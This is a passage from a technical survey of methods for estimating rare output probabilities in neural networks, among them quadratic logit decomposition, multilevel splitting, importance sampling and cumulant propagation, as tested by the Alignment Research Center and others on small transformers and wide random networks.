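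The Gaussian estimator's result is worse than it looks. Far out, a Gaussian tail probability behaves like exp(−k²/2), where k is the distance in standard deviations. Raising it to the power c has the same effect as multiplying the standard deviation by 1/√c, so the fit already forgives any error in the spread that the tokens share. Even so, the estimator improved on a constant by only 0.09 to 0.14. In these models, then, the number of standard deviations between a token and victory says very little about how often it wins. (Gaussian extrapolation served again as a baseline in the 2026 experiments on random networks.)

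Quadratic logit decomposition did much better with one layer, but its advantage over the constant shrank from 0.79 to 0.46 as the models grew. Extra samples eventually stopped improving it, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

Importance sampling performed better, but the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why the center's researchers remained more interested in the other approach. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit value used in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, so importance sampling returns zero, but treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, an excellent estimate.

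Another reason to extrapolate is that training could lower an extrapolated estimate without any input that causes the failure. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate requires such inputs, because it amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

The argument shows that searching for inputs must sometimes fail, but not that fitting a distribution to the last layer will succeed in those cases. A hash function is also unusual because its outputs are designed to look random. The Alignment Research Center hopes for more accurate methods that model the activations layer by layer. Covariance propagation does this with Gaussians. Wu expects it to lose accuracy as activations become less Gaussian, and suggests using mixtures of Gaussians or higher moments instead.

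### Splitting the rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with the same models and input distributions. They found a bug in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition that caused the search for the shortest vector to wrongly reject some candidates. Fixing the bug improved the method, so the 2024 losses make it look somewhat worse than it is.

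They also introduced an estimator that replaces recombination with an explicit distribution. It gives each whitened component an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's: it exceeds 4 with probability 0.52%, about 160 times the standard normal figure. The estimator then uses adaptive multilevel splitting, an established technique for rare events:

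1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from real inputs, and score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
2. Set a level that about 40% of the vectors exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again, then move each one through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution but may not fall below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level until the level reaches zero, where the target wins. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions.

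A probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹. No round requires sampling a rare event. But each estimate took 408 seconds on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for quadratic logit decomposition and 72 to 132 seconds for importance sampling. These times do not include the shared activation samples.

### A different loss and a different winner

Parulekar and Liu object to the fit that Wu and Hilton applied before scoring, because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own loss accepts the raw estimates and puts a large but finite penalty on zero. It has a parameter α that controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from the cap. At α = 1.5 the loss is symmetric, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor m in either direction costs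 about

2√m + 2/√m − 4.

A thousandfold error therefore costs 59 in either direction when α = 1.5. When α = 2, a thousandfold underestimate costs 992 and a thousandfold overestimate only 5.9. The table gives the average losses for models with one, two and four layers:

| Estimator | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,017, 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |
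| Importance sampling, token by token | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Importance sampling fell from first place in 2024 to last. For the rarest targets, it often found no triggering input and returned zero, and the constant b no longer turned those zeros into sensible estimates. The drop shows that much of its 2024 lead came from the fit. It doesn't prove that importance sampling is the worst method, because the penalty for a zero depends on where the cap is set.

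Of the two extrapolation methods, splitting is clearly more accurate under symmetric penalties in the one- and four-layer models, and the two are about level in the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, quadratic logit decomposition does better in all three models because most of its errors are overestimates. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to activations that have heavy tails, a few dominant dimensions, and dependence that remains after whitening.

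The overestimates are worst for the rarest tokens. The next table, for the four-layer model, expresses each average symmetric loss as the error factor that would produce it if every token had the same error. Typical errors are smaller than these factors because the worst tokens dominate the averages.

| True probability, per billion inputs | Quadratic logit decomposition | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
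| 1 to 5 | 2,500 | 130 |
| 5 to 12 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 12 to 47 | 590 | 65 |
| 47 to 470 | 350 | 150 |
| More than 470 | 46 | 300 |

The probabilities treated as true are estimates. An event with probability one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. That error is far too small to explain discrepancies by factors in the hundreds. Splitting has an advantage only for rarer events, and the older method is better for the most common group.

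Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might prefer the method that overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition. That would make sense if the method reliably overestimated, but its losses show that it does not. When true probabilities are at least 10⁻⁹, an overestimate can produce a loss of at most 19.7 at α = 2, because an estimate cannot exceed 1. The method's average loss on hexadecimal inputs in the two-layer model was 14,600, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low.

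### What a Gaussian misses in a trained transformer

Splitting also allows a cleaner test of the Gaussian assumption than the 2024 baseline did. That baseline fitted a Gaussian to the difference between the target's logit and the highest of some 48,000 logits, but the maximum of many variables is not Gaussian even when the variables are. Parulekar and Liu instead modeled the last hidden vector as Gaussian, with its sampled mean and covariance, and used splitting to determine when the target has the highest logit. Perfect covariance propagation would give the same Gaussian at this point in the network.

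They tried 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions in the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On hexadecimal inputs, the results were:

| Distribution of each whitened component | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
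| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |

The choice made much less difference on English words and Python code, so a Gaussian fit to the last layer of the same network can fail badly or work tolerably depending on the inputs. Twelve tokens is a small sample, but eleven failures out of twelve are hard to attribute to chance. The default version with five degrees of freedom also stopped failing on the hexadecimal inputs when the components shared a common heavy tail instead of being independent. The dependence between components therefore matters as well as the shape of each component's distribution.

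More computation would not have fixed these estimates, because the error appears to come from the fitted distribution. When Parulekar and Liu ran the same estimates five times, differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the logarithmic error. The random steps also explored each level quickly. Across tokens, the standard deviation of this error was between 0.6 and 1.8 orders of magnitude for quadratic logit decomposition and between 0.7 and 3.1 for splitting, so a single estimate from either method is very uncertain.

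Another problem, which a better fit might not solve, is that the activation vectors that yield the target output may not correspond to any string of tokens. A smooth distribution still gives these vectors some probability, and the calculation cannot distinguish them from vectors that an input could produce. Propagated Gaussians have the same defect.

### Attention remains untested

These experiments all sampled the last layer directly instead of propagating moments through a transformer, so they do not show how far a calculated mean and covariance would be from the sampled ones. A layer-by-layer calculation would have to pass through attention, for which Kuang and Lin have no exact formula because of the softmax.

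The input is also hard to approximate with a Gaussian. The tokens are independent, so the mean and covariance of their embeddings are easy to compute. But each embedding comes from a finite list, which is very short for hexadecimal characters, and a Gaussian with the same moments spreads its probability over vectors that no token has. In a wide layer, sums over many inputs might smooth out this discreteness. However, a transformer's residual connections also carry the last token's embedding directly towards the output, where the discreteness may remain.

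The evidence also covers only models with up to four layers, independent input tokens and one-token outputs. The failures that worry safety researchers involve long answers or sequences of actions. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harmful full-length answers, but for a fixed prompt, so the randomness comes from sampling the model's output and there is no input distribution to propagate.

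Hilton says that the kind of method the team wants would make far more use of the intermediate layers, and that nobody has shown such methods to match sampling in realistic transformers. A trained model contains a great deal of structure, which an estimator has to find before using it. The team therefore went back to fully connected networks with random weights, which have no such structure.

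## Cumulant propagation beyond the Gaussian (2022 to 2026)

A Gaussian closure keeps only a layer's means and covariances. Cumulant propagation also keeps statistics that measure skewness, heavy tails and dependence among three or more neurons. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center introduced it in 2022, and by 2026 they had a version that could estimate the mean output of some wide random networks with far less computation than sampling. The extra statistics also correct the estimated tail, although the correction can make a small probability estimate negative.

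### Cumulants

A moment such as E[XYZ] mixes several things together. It can be large because the three means are large, because two of the variables are correlated, or because all three interact. A joint cumulant, written κ[X, Y, Z], isolates the last part. Its definition is the partition formula: split the variables into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each split, and add up the products. The total must equal the moment. For one, two and three variables this gives

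E[X] = κ[X],

E[XY] = κ[X, Y] + κ[X]κ[Y],

E[XYZ] = κ[X, Y, Z] + κ[X, Y]κ[Z] + κ[X, Z]κ[Y] + κ[Y, Z]κ[X] + κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z].

The first-order cumulant is therefore the mean, and the second-order cumulant is the covariance. A variable can appear more than once in a cumulant, as in the third cumulant of X, κ₃ = κ[X, X, X]. Dividing κ₃ by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the fourth power of the standard deviation gives the excess kurtosis, which is positive for most heavy-tailed distributions.

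The rth cumulant of a random variable X is the coefficient of tʳ/r! in the expansion of log E[exp(tX)]. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this logarithm is μt + σ²t²/2, so every cumulant from the third on is zero. A nonzero value for any of these higher cumulants measures a departure from the Gaussian. For example, a standard normal variable that has passed through a ReLU has a skewness of 1.64, and a coin toss worth +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2.

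The cumulants of a sum of independent variables are the sums of their cumulants. The sum of m independent copies of X therefore has m times the third cumulant of X and √m times its standard deviation. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, so it shrinks like 1/√m. The average of 100 independent ReLUs of the kind just mentioned has a skewness of 0.16. This quantifies the central limit theorem, and it is why we can hope to describe a wide layer with only a few cumulants.

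### From circuits to networks

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which combine Gaussian inputs by adding and multiplying. The crudest estimate multiplies the means at every product, which gives z² a mean of 0 when z is standard normal, although the true mean is 1. Tracking covariances fixes this, but the covariance between a product of two variables and a third variable depends on the mean of the product of all three. They estimate that mean by assuming that the three variables are jointly Gaussian, which is the same as setting their third joint cumulant to zero. Cumulant propagation extends this rule to higher orders by tracking the cumulants up to some order and treating all the others as zero.

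The rule can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which is impossible. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. Setting the sixth cumulant to zero gives an estimate of −9,085 for the average of (100X − X³)². (Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they use 100 for the fourth moment instead of 103.) One variable with these first five cumulants is 0 except on one input in 103, when it is √103 or −√103 with equal probability. Its sixth cumulant is 9,094, and the true average of the square is 9. A neuron that rarely switches on can therefore have higher cumulants that are much larger than its lower ones, so zero is a poor estimate of the higher ones.

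Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) applied cumulants to neural networks in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. They argue that a pre-activation's higher cumulants shrink as the previous layer gets wider, so means and covariances are mostly sufficient inside the network. The first layer is an exception when the data have few components and are far from Gaussian. On a task with two inputs and four Gaussian clusters, they propagated each cluster separately and compared the resulting mixture with the network's outputs. The KL divergence was small, but it rose mildly with depth and was larger in trained networks than in random ones. They were studying how networks learn to classify, and they point out that only the mean and covariance of the output affect training with a squared-error loss, so they did not need to estimate the tail.

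(All of these cumulants describe one particular network with random inputs. A separate literature, which includes Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, studies cumulants over random weights with the inputs held fixed. Those describe a typical network, so they cannot give the output of a specific one.)

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the 2026 method takes the same general approach as the 2022 one, but several details are new and essential for accuracy. The team found these details only after making it an explicit goal to beat random sampling.

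### Through the weights and the activation function

The step through the weights is exact, as it is for covariances. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum, and a joint cumulant is linear in each of its variables, so

κ[zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ] = Σ WᵢₐWⱼᵦW_kc κ[xₐ, xᵦ, x_c],

where the sum runs over all a, b and c (b appears as β in the subscripts). A layer of n neurons has nʳ cumulants of order r. Multiplying by the weights one index at a time takes about nʳ⁺¹ operations.

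At the activation function g, Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion. It writes g as a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated with each other when the input is normal. If a pre-activation z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and u = (z − μ)/σ, then

g(z) = c₀ + c₁σu + (c₂σ²/2)(u² − 1) + (c₃σ³/6)(u³ − 3u) + …

The coefficient cₖ is the k-th derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input, for a Gaussian input. These are the same numbers that appear in the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the expansion begins

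0.399 + 0.5u + 0.199(u² − 1) − 0.017(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) + …

Truncating the series after any term gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian density, so the fit is best where inputs are common. At u = 3 the terms shown give 3.00, almost exactly the correct value, but at u = 5 they give −0.26 instead of 5.

Wu and colleagues write the joint cumulants of several neurons' outputs as a sum over diagrams, which they get by multiplying out the neurons' Hermite expansions. A neuron that contributes its k-th Hermite term gets k legs and a factor of cₖ/k!. Each diagram groups the legs of all the neurons into bundles, and each bundle contributes the joint cumulant of the pre-activations whose legs it contains. The sum includes only diagrams whose bundles connect all the neurons. It excludes any diagram with a bundle of one or two legs from a single neuron,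 because the coefficients already account for the mean and variance of that neuron's pre-activation.

With two neurons and Gaussian pre-activations, only bundles of two legs contribute, and each must join one neuron to the other. There are k! ways to pair k legs with k legs, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/k!, and the diagrams sum to the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. With three neurons, the simplest diagrams are chains. Each contributes the product of c₁ for each end neuron, c₂ for the middle neuron, and the two covariances along the chain. Because of these chains, a ReLU layer's outputs have nonzero third cumulants even when its inputs are Gaussian.

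For the mean of one neuron, the formula becomes

E[g(z)] = c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

The coin toss has a true mean of 0.5 after a ReLU, and the Gaussian estimate is 0.399. Including the fourth cumulant, which is −2, raises the estimate to 0.432, and also including the sixth raises it to 0.459.

### Why repeated neurons need special treatment

The user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm sets most cumulants above it to zero. The resulting error depends on how fast the cumulants shrink with the width n. For random weights, Wu and colleagues show that covariances between different neurons are typically of order 1/√n and third cumulants of order 1/n. Each further order is smaller by another factor of √n, so a wide network should need only a few orders.

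Cumulants in which neurons repeat can break this pattern. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, and it does not shrink as the layer widens. Consider two ReLUs with standard normal inputs in a layer of width 256, where a typical input covariance is about 1/16. The first term of the series gives their output covariance to within about 2%, and it would be more accurate in a wider layer. For a neuron paired with itself, the input covariance is 1, so the first term gives an output variance of 0.25 at every width, which is 27% below the correct 0.341.

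Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of the activation function as well. The variance of an output h is E[h²] − E[h]², and both averages involve only a single Gaussian integral, so there is no series to cut off. Similarly,

κ[hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ] = κ[hᵢ², hⱼ] − 2E[hᵢ]κ[hᵢ, hⱼ],

which replaces a repeated neuron with a squared one. They call the cumulants on the right power cumulants. All the neurons inside each of them are different, so the neglected terms shrink with width as they should.

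A second adjustment applies when K is odd. With K = 3, the method cannot drop fourth cumulants of the form κ[xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ], because they are of order 1/n, as large as the third cumulants. But it only needs to store their sum over all i and j, because the random weights of the next layer mix them thoroughly enough that this single number gives the required accuracy. With K = 1, the corresponding number is the total variance of the layer.

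The version with K = 2 is short enough to write out in full:

```
μ ← 0
Σ ← identity matrix
for each weight matrix W, from first to last:
    μ ← Wμ
    Σ ← WΣWᵀ
    if an activation function g follows:
        for each neuron i, let Y be normal
        with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ, and compute
            aᵢ = E[g(Y)]
            bᵢ = E[g(Y)²]
            cᵢ = E[g(Y)(Y − μᵢ)] / Σᵢᵢ
        μᵢ ← aᵢ            for every i
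        Σᵢᵢ ← bᵢ − aᵢ²      for every i
        Σᵢⱼ ← cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ       for i ≠ j
return μ
```

For a ReLU, cᵢ is the probability that the neuron is on. This method propagates covariances, computing the variances exactly but keeping only the first term of the series for covariances. According to Wu and colleagues, using exact covariances like those of Kuang and Lin would hardly improve the estimated mean in a wide random network, because the correction is smaller than the error from omitting third cumulants and similar terms.

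In tests on networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm's mean squared error stopped falling as the networks became wider if both adjustments were removed. With the adjustments, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the width was large.

### Storing third cumulants in factors

With K = 3 and a width of n = 256, a layer has 16.8 million third cumulants, and multiplying them by the weights takes time proportional to n⁴. Wu and colleagues avoid building the full table of cumulants by writing it as a sum of products of three vectors. The algorithm stores these vectors as the columns of three matrices A, B and C, so applying the weight matrix W only requires replacing them with WA, WB and WC.

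Each layer adds about 6n columns because the activation function creates new third cumulants. For L hidden layers, the running time is therefore proportional to n³L² for the factorised version, instead of n⁴L for the unfactorised one, and both give identical answers. Going by the leading terms of the published operation counts, factorising reduces the number of operations by a factor of about five at width 256 with four hidden layers, but it is slower in a deep enough network.

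There is also an "augmented" version, which keeps more of the cumulants just above order K in exchange for some extra computation.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove their guarantees for networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, where n is the width. As n grows, the mean squared error of the estimated output mean, averaged over the random weights, is of order 1/nᴷ. The basic algorithm takes time of order nᴷ⁺¹, and the factorised algorithm takes time of order nᴷ when K is at least 3.

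They state the result in terms of a target ε² for the mean squared error. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Their first theorem is that the basic algorithm can match this. Their second is that the factorised algorithm takes only n/ε², which is n times faster, if the target is of order 1/n² or smaller. (In both theorems the target may not shrink faster than every power of n.)

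The advantage of a factor of n over sampling is a worst case, because K must be a whole number. A target slightly below 1/n² already requires the full computation for K = 3. If the target is exactly 1/n³, sampling takes time of order n⁵ and the factorised algorithm takes time of order n³, so the advantage is a factor of n². These estimates omit the constants, which depend on K and the depth.

The proof goes layer by layer. Averaging over the random weights leaves only the terms in which the weights pair up. Counting the free indices in these terms shows how fast each cumulant shrinks with width. Applying the same count to the errors shows that an error of order 1/n^(K/2) in one layer produces an error of the same order in the next.

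Three of the conditions matter for tail estimates. First, the proofs cover only polynomials, which excludes ReLU and the step function that turns an output into a probability. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to general activation functions but have not done so. Second, the error is an average over random networks, so it does not bound the error for a particular network that has been trained or chosen. Third, and most important, the guarantee is about absolute error. With K = 3 and a width of 256, 1/nᴷ corresponds to a typical error of 0.00024, leaving aside the constant. That is very small for an output whose standard deviation is around 1, but it is 240 times a probability of one in a million.

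### Accuracy for means

The experiments use ReLU networks with random weights and treat the average over 17 billion random inputs as the true value. They compare against sampling by counting arithmetic operations. A thousandfold advantage can mean either a thousandth of the squared error for the same number of operations or a thousandth of the operations for the same error.

At width 256, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Their error grows with depth, while sampling error doesn't. Quasi-random sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The results were similar for GELU and tanh.

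The algorithm compares much less favourably with sampling in running time than in operation counts. On modern graphics processors, it was still faster than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center says it is often slower otherwise. Most of the running time goes on a small share of the operations, which the team wrote in plain Python. The operation counts also leave out redundant work on symmetric tables of cumulants, which specialised code could avoid. Both problems look fixable, but no existing program achieves the large speedups that the operation counts suggest.

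Because the estimates are differentiable, they can also be used for training. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on a propagated estimate of the loss, with K = 2, to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They treated the two networks as one larger network with a duplicated input, so that the same calculation gave the covariance between their outputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with 36 random inputs per step. One possible reason they give is that the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

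That is the main obstacle to using the method on networks people care about. In a trained network, a few specific high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones, as with the rare switch. The Alignment Research Center suspects the algorithm will need some form of "advice" on which cumulants to track, updated at each step of training. It has not yet shown how to produce this advice.

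### What skewness does to a tail

A tail probability is the mean of a step function, so the formula for the mean of a single neuron applies to it. Take a threshold k standard deviations above the mean. The leading term c₀ is Q(k), the Gaussian tail formula, and working out c₃ gives

P(output > t) ≈ Q(k) + (skewness/6)(k² − 1)φ(k),

where φ is the standard normal density. With a skewness of 0.1, the correction adds 44% to the estimate at three standard deviations, 106% at four and 207% at five. The table compares it with a gamma distribution of the same skewness, and with the mirror image of that distribution, whose skewness is −0.1:

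| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Corrected, skewness 0.1 | Gamma | Corrected, skewness −0.1 | Mirrored gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | −3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

At three standard deviations, the correction removes most of the error in both directions. At five standard deviations, it still helps when the skewness is positive, reducing a 5.7-fold underestimate to a 1.9-fold one. When the skewness is negative, it gives a negative probability at four standard deviations and beyond.

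The correction, as a fraction of Q(k), is roughly k³ × skewness/6. It becomes as large as Q(k) when k is near the cube root of 6/|skewness|, which is 3.9 for a skewness of 0.1 and 8.4 for 0.01. Beyond that distance, a negative skewness always gives a negative estimate. The ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail behaves more like the exponential of this fraction, and the formula keeps only the first two terms of that exponential. Using the full exponential keeps the estimate positive, but at five standard deviations it is too high by a factor of 1.4 for the gamma distribution and 1.6 for its mirror image.

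The correction can help even when the skewness is large. The average of 100 correlated ReLUs in the section on covariance propagation has a skewness of 3.5, and the Gaussian formula estimated its tail probability at 0.003%, about 400 times too low. Including the skewness raises the estimate to 0.12%, which is still ten times too low.

### Why more terms eventually stop helping

Adding the next terms, which involve the fourth cumulant and the square of the third, brings the estimate for the gamma distribution at five standard deviations to within 16% of the true value. For the mirror image of that distribution, the estimate goes from negative to nine times too high. For many distributions the series does not converge, so adding more terms may not make the estimate accurate.

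A rare component with a large variance shows why. Suppose that an output is normal with variance 3 on one input in 1,000, and that on the other inputs it is normal with a variance just under 1, so that the overall variance is exactly 1. Expand its density around the standard normal density. At the centre of the distribution, the term of order 2m that comes from a component with probability p and variance v has a relative size of

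p × |v − 1|ᵐ × (2m choose m)/4ᵐ.

The last factor falls only slowly, like 1/√m, so the terms shrink to zero if v is less than 2 but eventually grow without limit if v is greater than 2, however small p is. In this example, the term of order 4 is 0.15% of the density, the term of order 20 is 18%, and the term of order 30 is nearly five times the density.

The series diverges for many networks. The steepest slope s of a ReLU network without biases acts as the standard deviation of its far tail, so the series diverges if s is more than √2 times the output's actual standard deviation. The ratio of s to the actual standard deviation is 1.7 for a single ReLU with a standard normal input and 2.24 for the network with the narrow steep direction. The series also diverges for the gamma distribution, because the distribution's upper tail eventually falls more slowly than that of any Gaussian, but the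 first few terms are useful.

Such a series is called asymptotic. With a fixed number of terms, the error shrinks as the network gets wider, but adding terms for a fixed network reduces the error only up to a point and then increases it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their sum may diverge when the activation function is not a polynomial, and they rely on cutting it off early. In their experiments, raising K sometimes increased the error in narrow networks, especially deep ones.

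## A direct test on rare events in random networks (2026)

The theorems about cumulant propagation cover average outputs, and the skewness correction can make a small probability estimate negative, so experiments are needed to show how well the method estimates rare events. Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of a propagated tail estimate, using random networks.

### The experiment

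The networks have four hidden layers of 256 neurons, random weights and standard normal inputs. The first three layers use ReLUs. The fourth uses a threshold function that returns 1 if the pre-activation is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output of each neuron in that layer is the probability that its pre-activation exceeds 3.

A single threshold gives a wide range of probabilities because the neurons have different means. In the infinite-width limit, with weights of variance 2/n in every layer, a pre-activation in the fourth layer has a standard deviation of 0.89 over random inputs, and its mean varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of 1.10. For a neuron with mean zero, the threshold is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 1 in 2,700. For a neuron with mean −1.1, the distance is 4.6 standard deviations and the probability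 is 1 in 500,000.

Wu and colleagues sorted the probabilities into seven ranges, each covering a factor of ten, and used 205 random seeds in all. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3, which tracks cumulants up to the third order and one summary number for the fourth. This takes about as many operations as running the network on N = 5,695 random inputs, so that was the budget for sampling. They defined the relative error within a range as

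√(average of (q − p)²) / √(average of p²),

where p is the true probability and q the estimate.

Plain sampling has a relative error of 100% when p is 1/N, or 1 in 5,695, and 1,000% when p is a hundred times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. At that lower probability, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. Sampling would need 6.3 million inputs to do as well, 1,100 times its budget. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 1 in 50 million. Below that, no method did significantly better than always answering zero.

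### Where the error comes from

The baselines help to separate errors in the moments from errors in the shape of the distribution. Two of them sample the statistics of each pre-activation in the fourth layer and then calculate the probability of exceeding 3 by formula. The table ranks the methods for probabilities below 1/N:

| Rank | Method | Mean and variance | Third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
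| 1 | Cumulant propagation | propagated | propagated |
| 2 | Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | sampled | sampled |
| 3 | Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | sampled | ignored |
| 4 | Answering zero | not needed | not needed |
| 5 | Plain sampling | not needed | not needed |

Gaussian extrapolation applies the Gaussian tail formula to sampled moments, much like the Gaussian logit difference in the language-model experiments. Wu and colleagues got similar results with propagated means and variances. They attribute most of the error to ignoring the third and higher cumulants. In these networks, then, covariance propagation gets the means and variances about right, and the error comes mainly from the formula that turns them into a probability.

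Even a skewness of 0.05 changes the tail probability at 4.6 standard deviations by about 80%, and measuring a skewness that small takes many samples. With 5,695 samples of a nearly Gaussian variable, the estimated skewness has a standard error of √(6/N), or 0.032, which by itself produces an error of 54% in the tail probability. This is probably why propagating the third cumulant worked better than sampling it. Sampling it was still better than ignoring it, so the true skewness in these networks is presumably often larger than 0.032.

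The skewness correction may also explain why the advantage eventually disappears. At a probability of one in 50 million, the threshold is about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and any skewness below −0.036 makes the corrected estimate negative.

None of the baselines was designed for rare events. The experiment left out importance sampling, multilevel splitting and the first-order reliability method, which can all estimate probabilities far below 1/N and are well suited to the Gaussian inputs used here. It therefore shows that cumulant propagation beats plain sampling and simple extrapolation, but not that it is the best method for a given amount of computation.

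### What the relative error can hide

The formula averages squared errors before dividing, so the largest probabilities in a range affect the result most. Suppose a range contains only two neurons, with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the estimate for the first is 10% off and the estimate for the second is −4 × 10⁻⁷, the relative error is 28%. The relative error can therefore be below 30% even when half the estimates are negative.

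The measure also treats underestimates leniently. An estimate 50 times too low has a relative error of 98%, and one a million times too low has an error of almost exactly 100%. An estimate three times too high has an error of 200%, which is worse than the 100% error from answering zero. Anyone worried about missing a danger would still much prefer the high estimate to zero, and it also scores better under the Itakura–Saito loss. So the methods may still provide useful information at probabilities where they fail to beat zero, but the published results do not show whether they do.

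Like the theorems, the measure also averages over random networks, so it gives no bound for a trained one.

### Why training makes the problem harder

Random weights make pre-activations nearly Gaussian, both through the central limit theorem and because weights of opposite sign cancel much of the skewness. Suppose a neuron receives the outputs of 256 independent ReLUs with standard normal inputs. Each output has a skewness of 1.64. The neuron's pre-activation has a skewness of 0.10 if all the weights are equal, but typically only 0.025 if they are independent Gaussians, because each output's third cumulant is multiplied by the cube of its weight, which can be negative. As the number of inputs n grows, the skewness shrinks like 1/√n with equal weights and like 1/n with random ones.

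Training need not preserve this cancellation. If it concentrates a neuron's weight equally on four of the 256 inputs, the skewness rises to 0.82. Mike Winer, a coauthor of the experiment, wrote in an online discussion that real trained networks do not have the jointly Gaussian behaviour of wide random ones.

Training can also create dependence that, unlike skewness, no low-order statistic reveals. For example, nine neurons could output +1 or −1 like independent fair coins while a tenth outputs their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every joint cumulant of different neurons is zero up to the ninth order. Only the tenth-order cumulant shows that the product of all ten is always +1. A method that stops at the third order would treat the ten as independent, and tracking the tenth-order cumulant for every group of ten in a layer of 256 neurons would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ cumulants.

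The "advice" that the Alignment Research Center wants to give its algorithm would have to identify such cumulants. The Center compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each update of the advice during training as the inductive step. In one proposal, the advice describes a structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. In a simple case, a weight matrix might be the sum of a random matrix and a few strong directions added by training. An estimator given those directions could track the distribution along each one in detail and treat the rest as nearly Gaussian. Wu and colleagues call this separating structure from randomness, a distinction they take from the mathematician Terence Tao.

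The Center wants to collect the advice during training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only its input-output behaviour, and the same could be done to a network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer argues that an observer who watched the structure form would not have this problem. Winer acknowledges that colleagues do not fully understand a single non-trivial case, and says continued failure on toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

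### The conjecture that sampling can always be matched

This plan is based on a conjecture that the Center calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any kind of network and any computational budget, some "mechanistic" estimator, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error no higher than that of random sampling. Wu and colleagues make the bolder conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with access to the training history can match any estimation procedure. They argue that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. If they are right, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

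Nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. One example is estimating how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if its count of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Sampling adds up the scores of m random numbers and divides by m. Winer's alternative assumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, so it counts every unchecked number as zero and divides the same total by 2³⁰.

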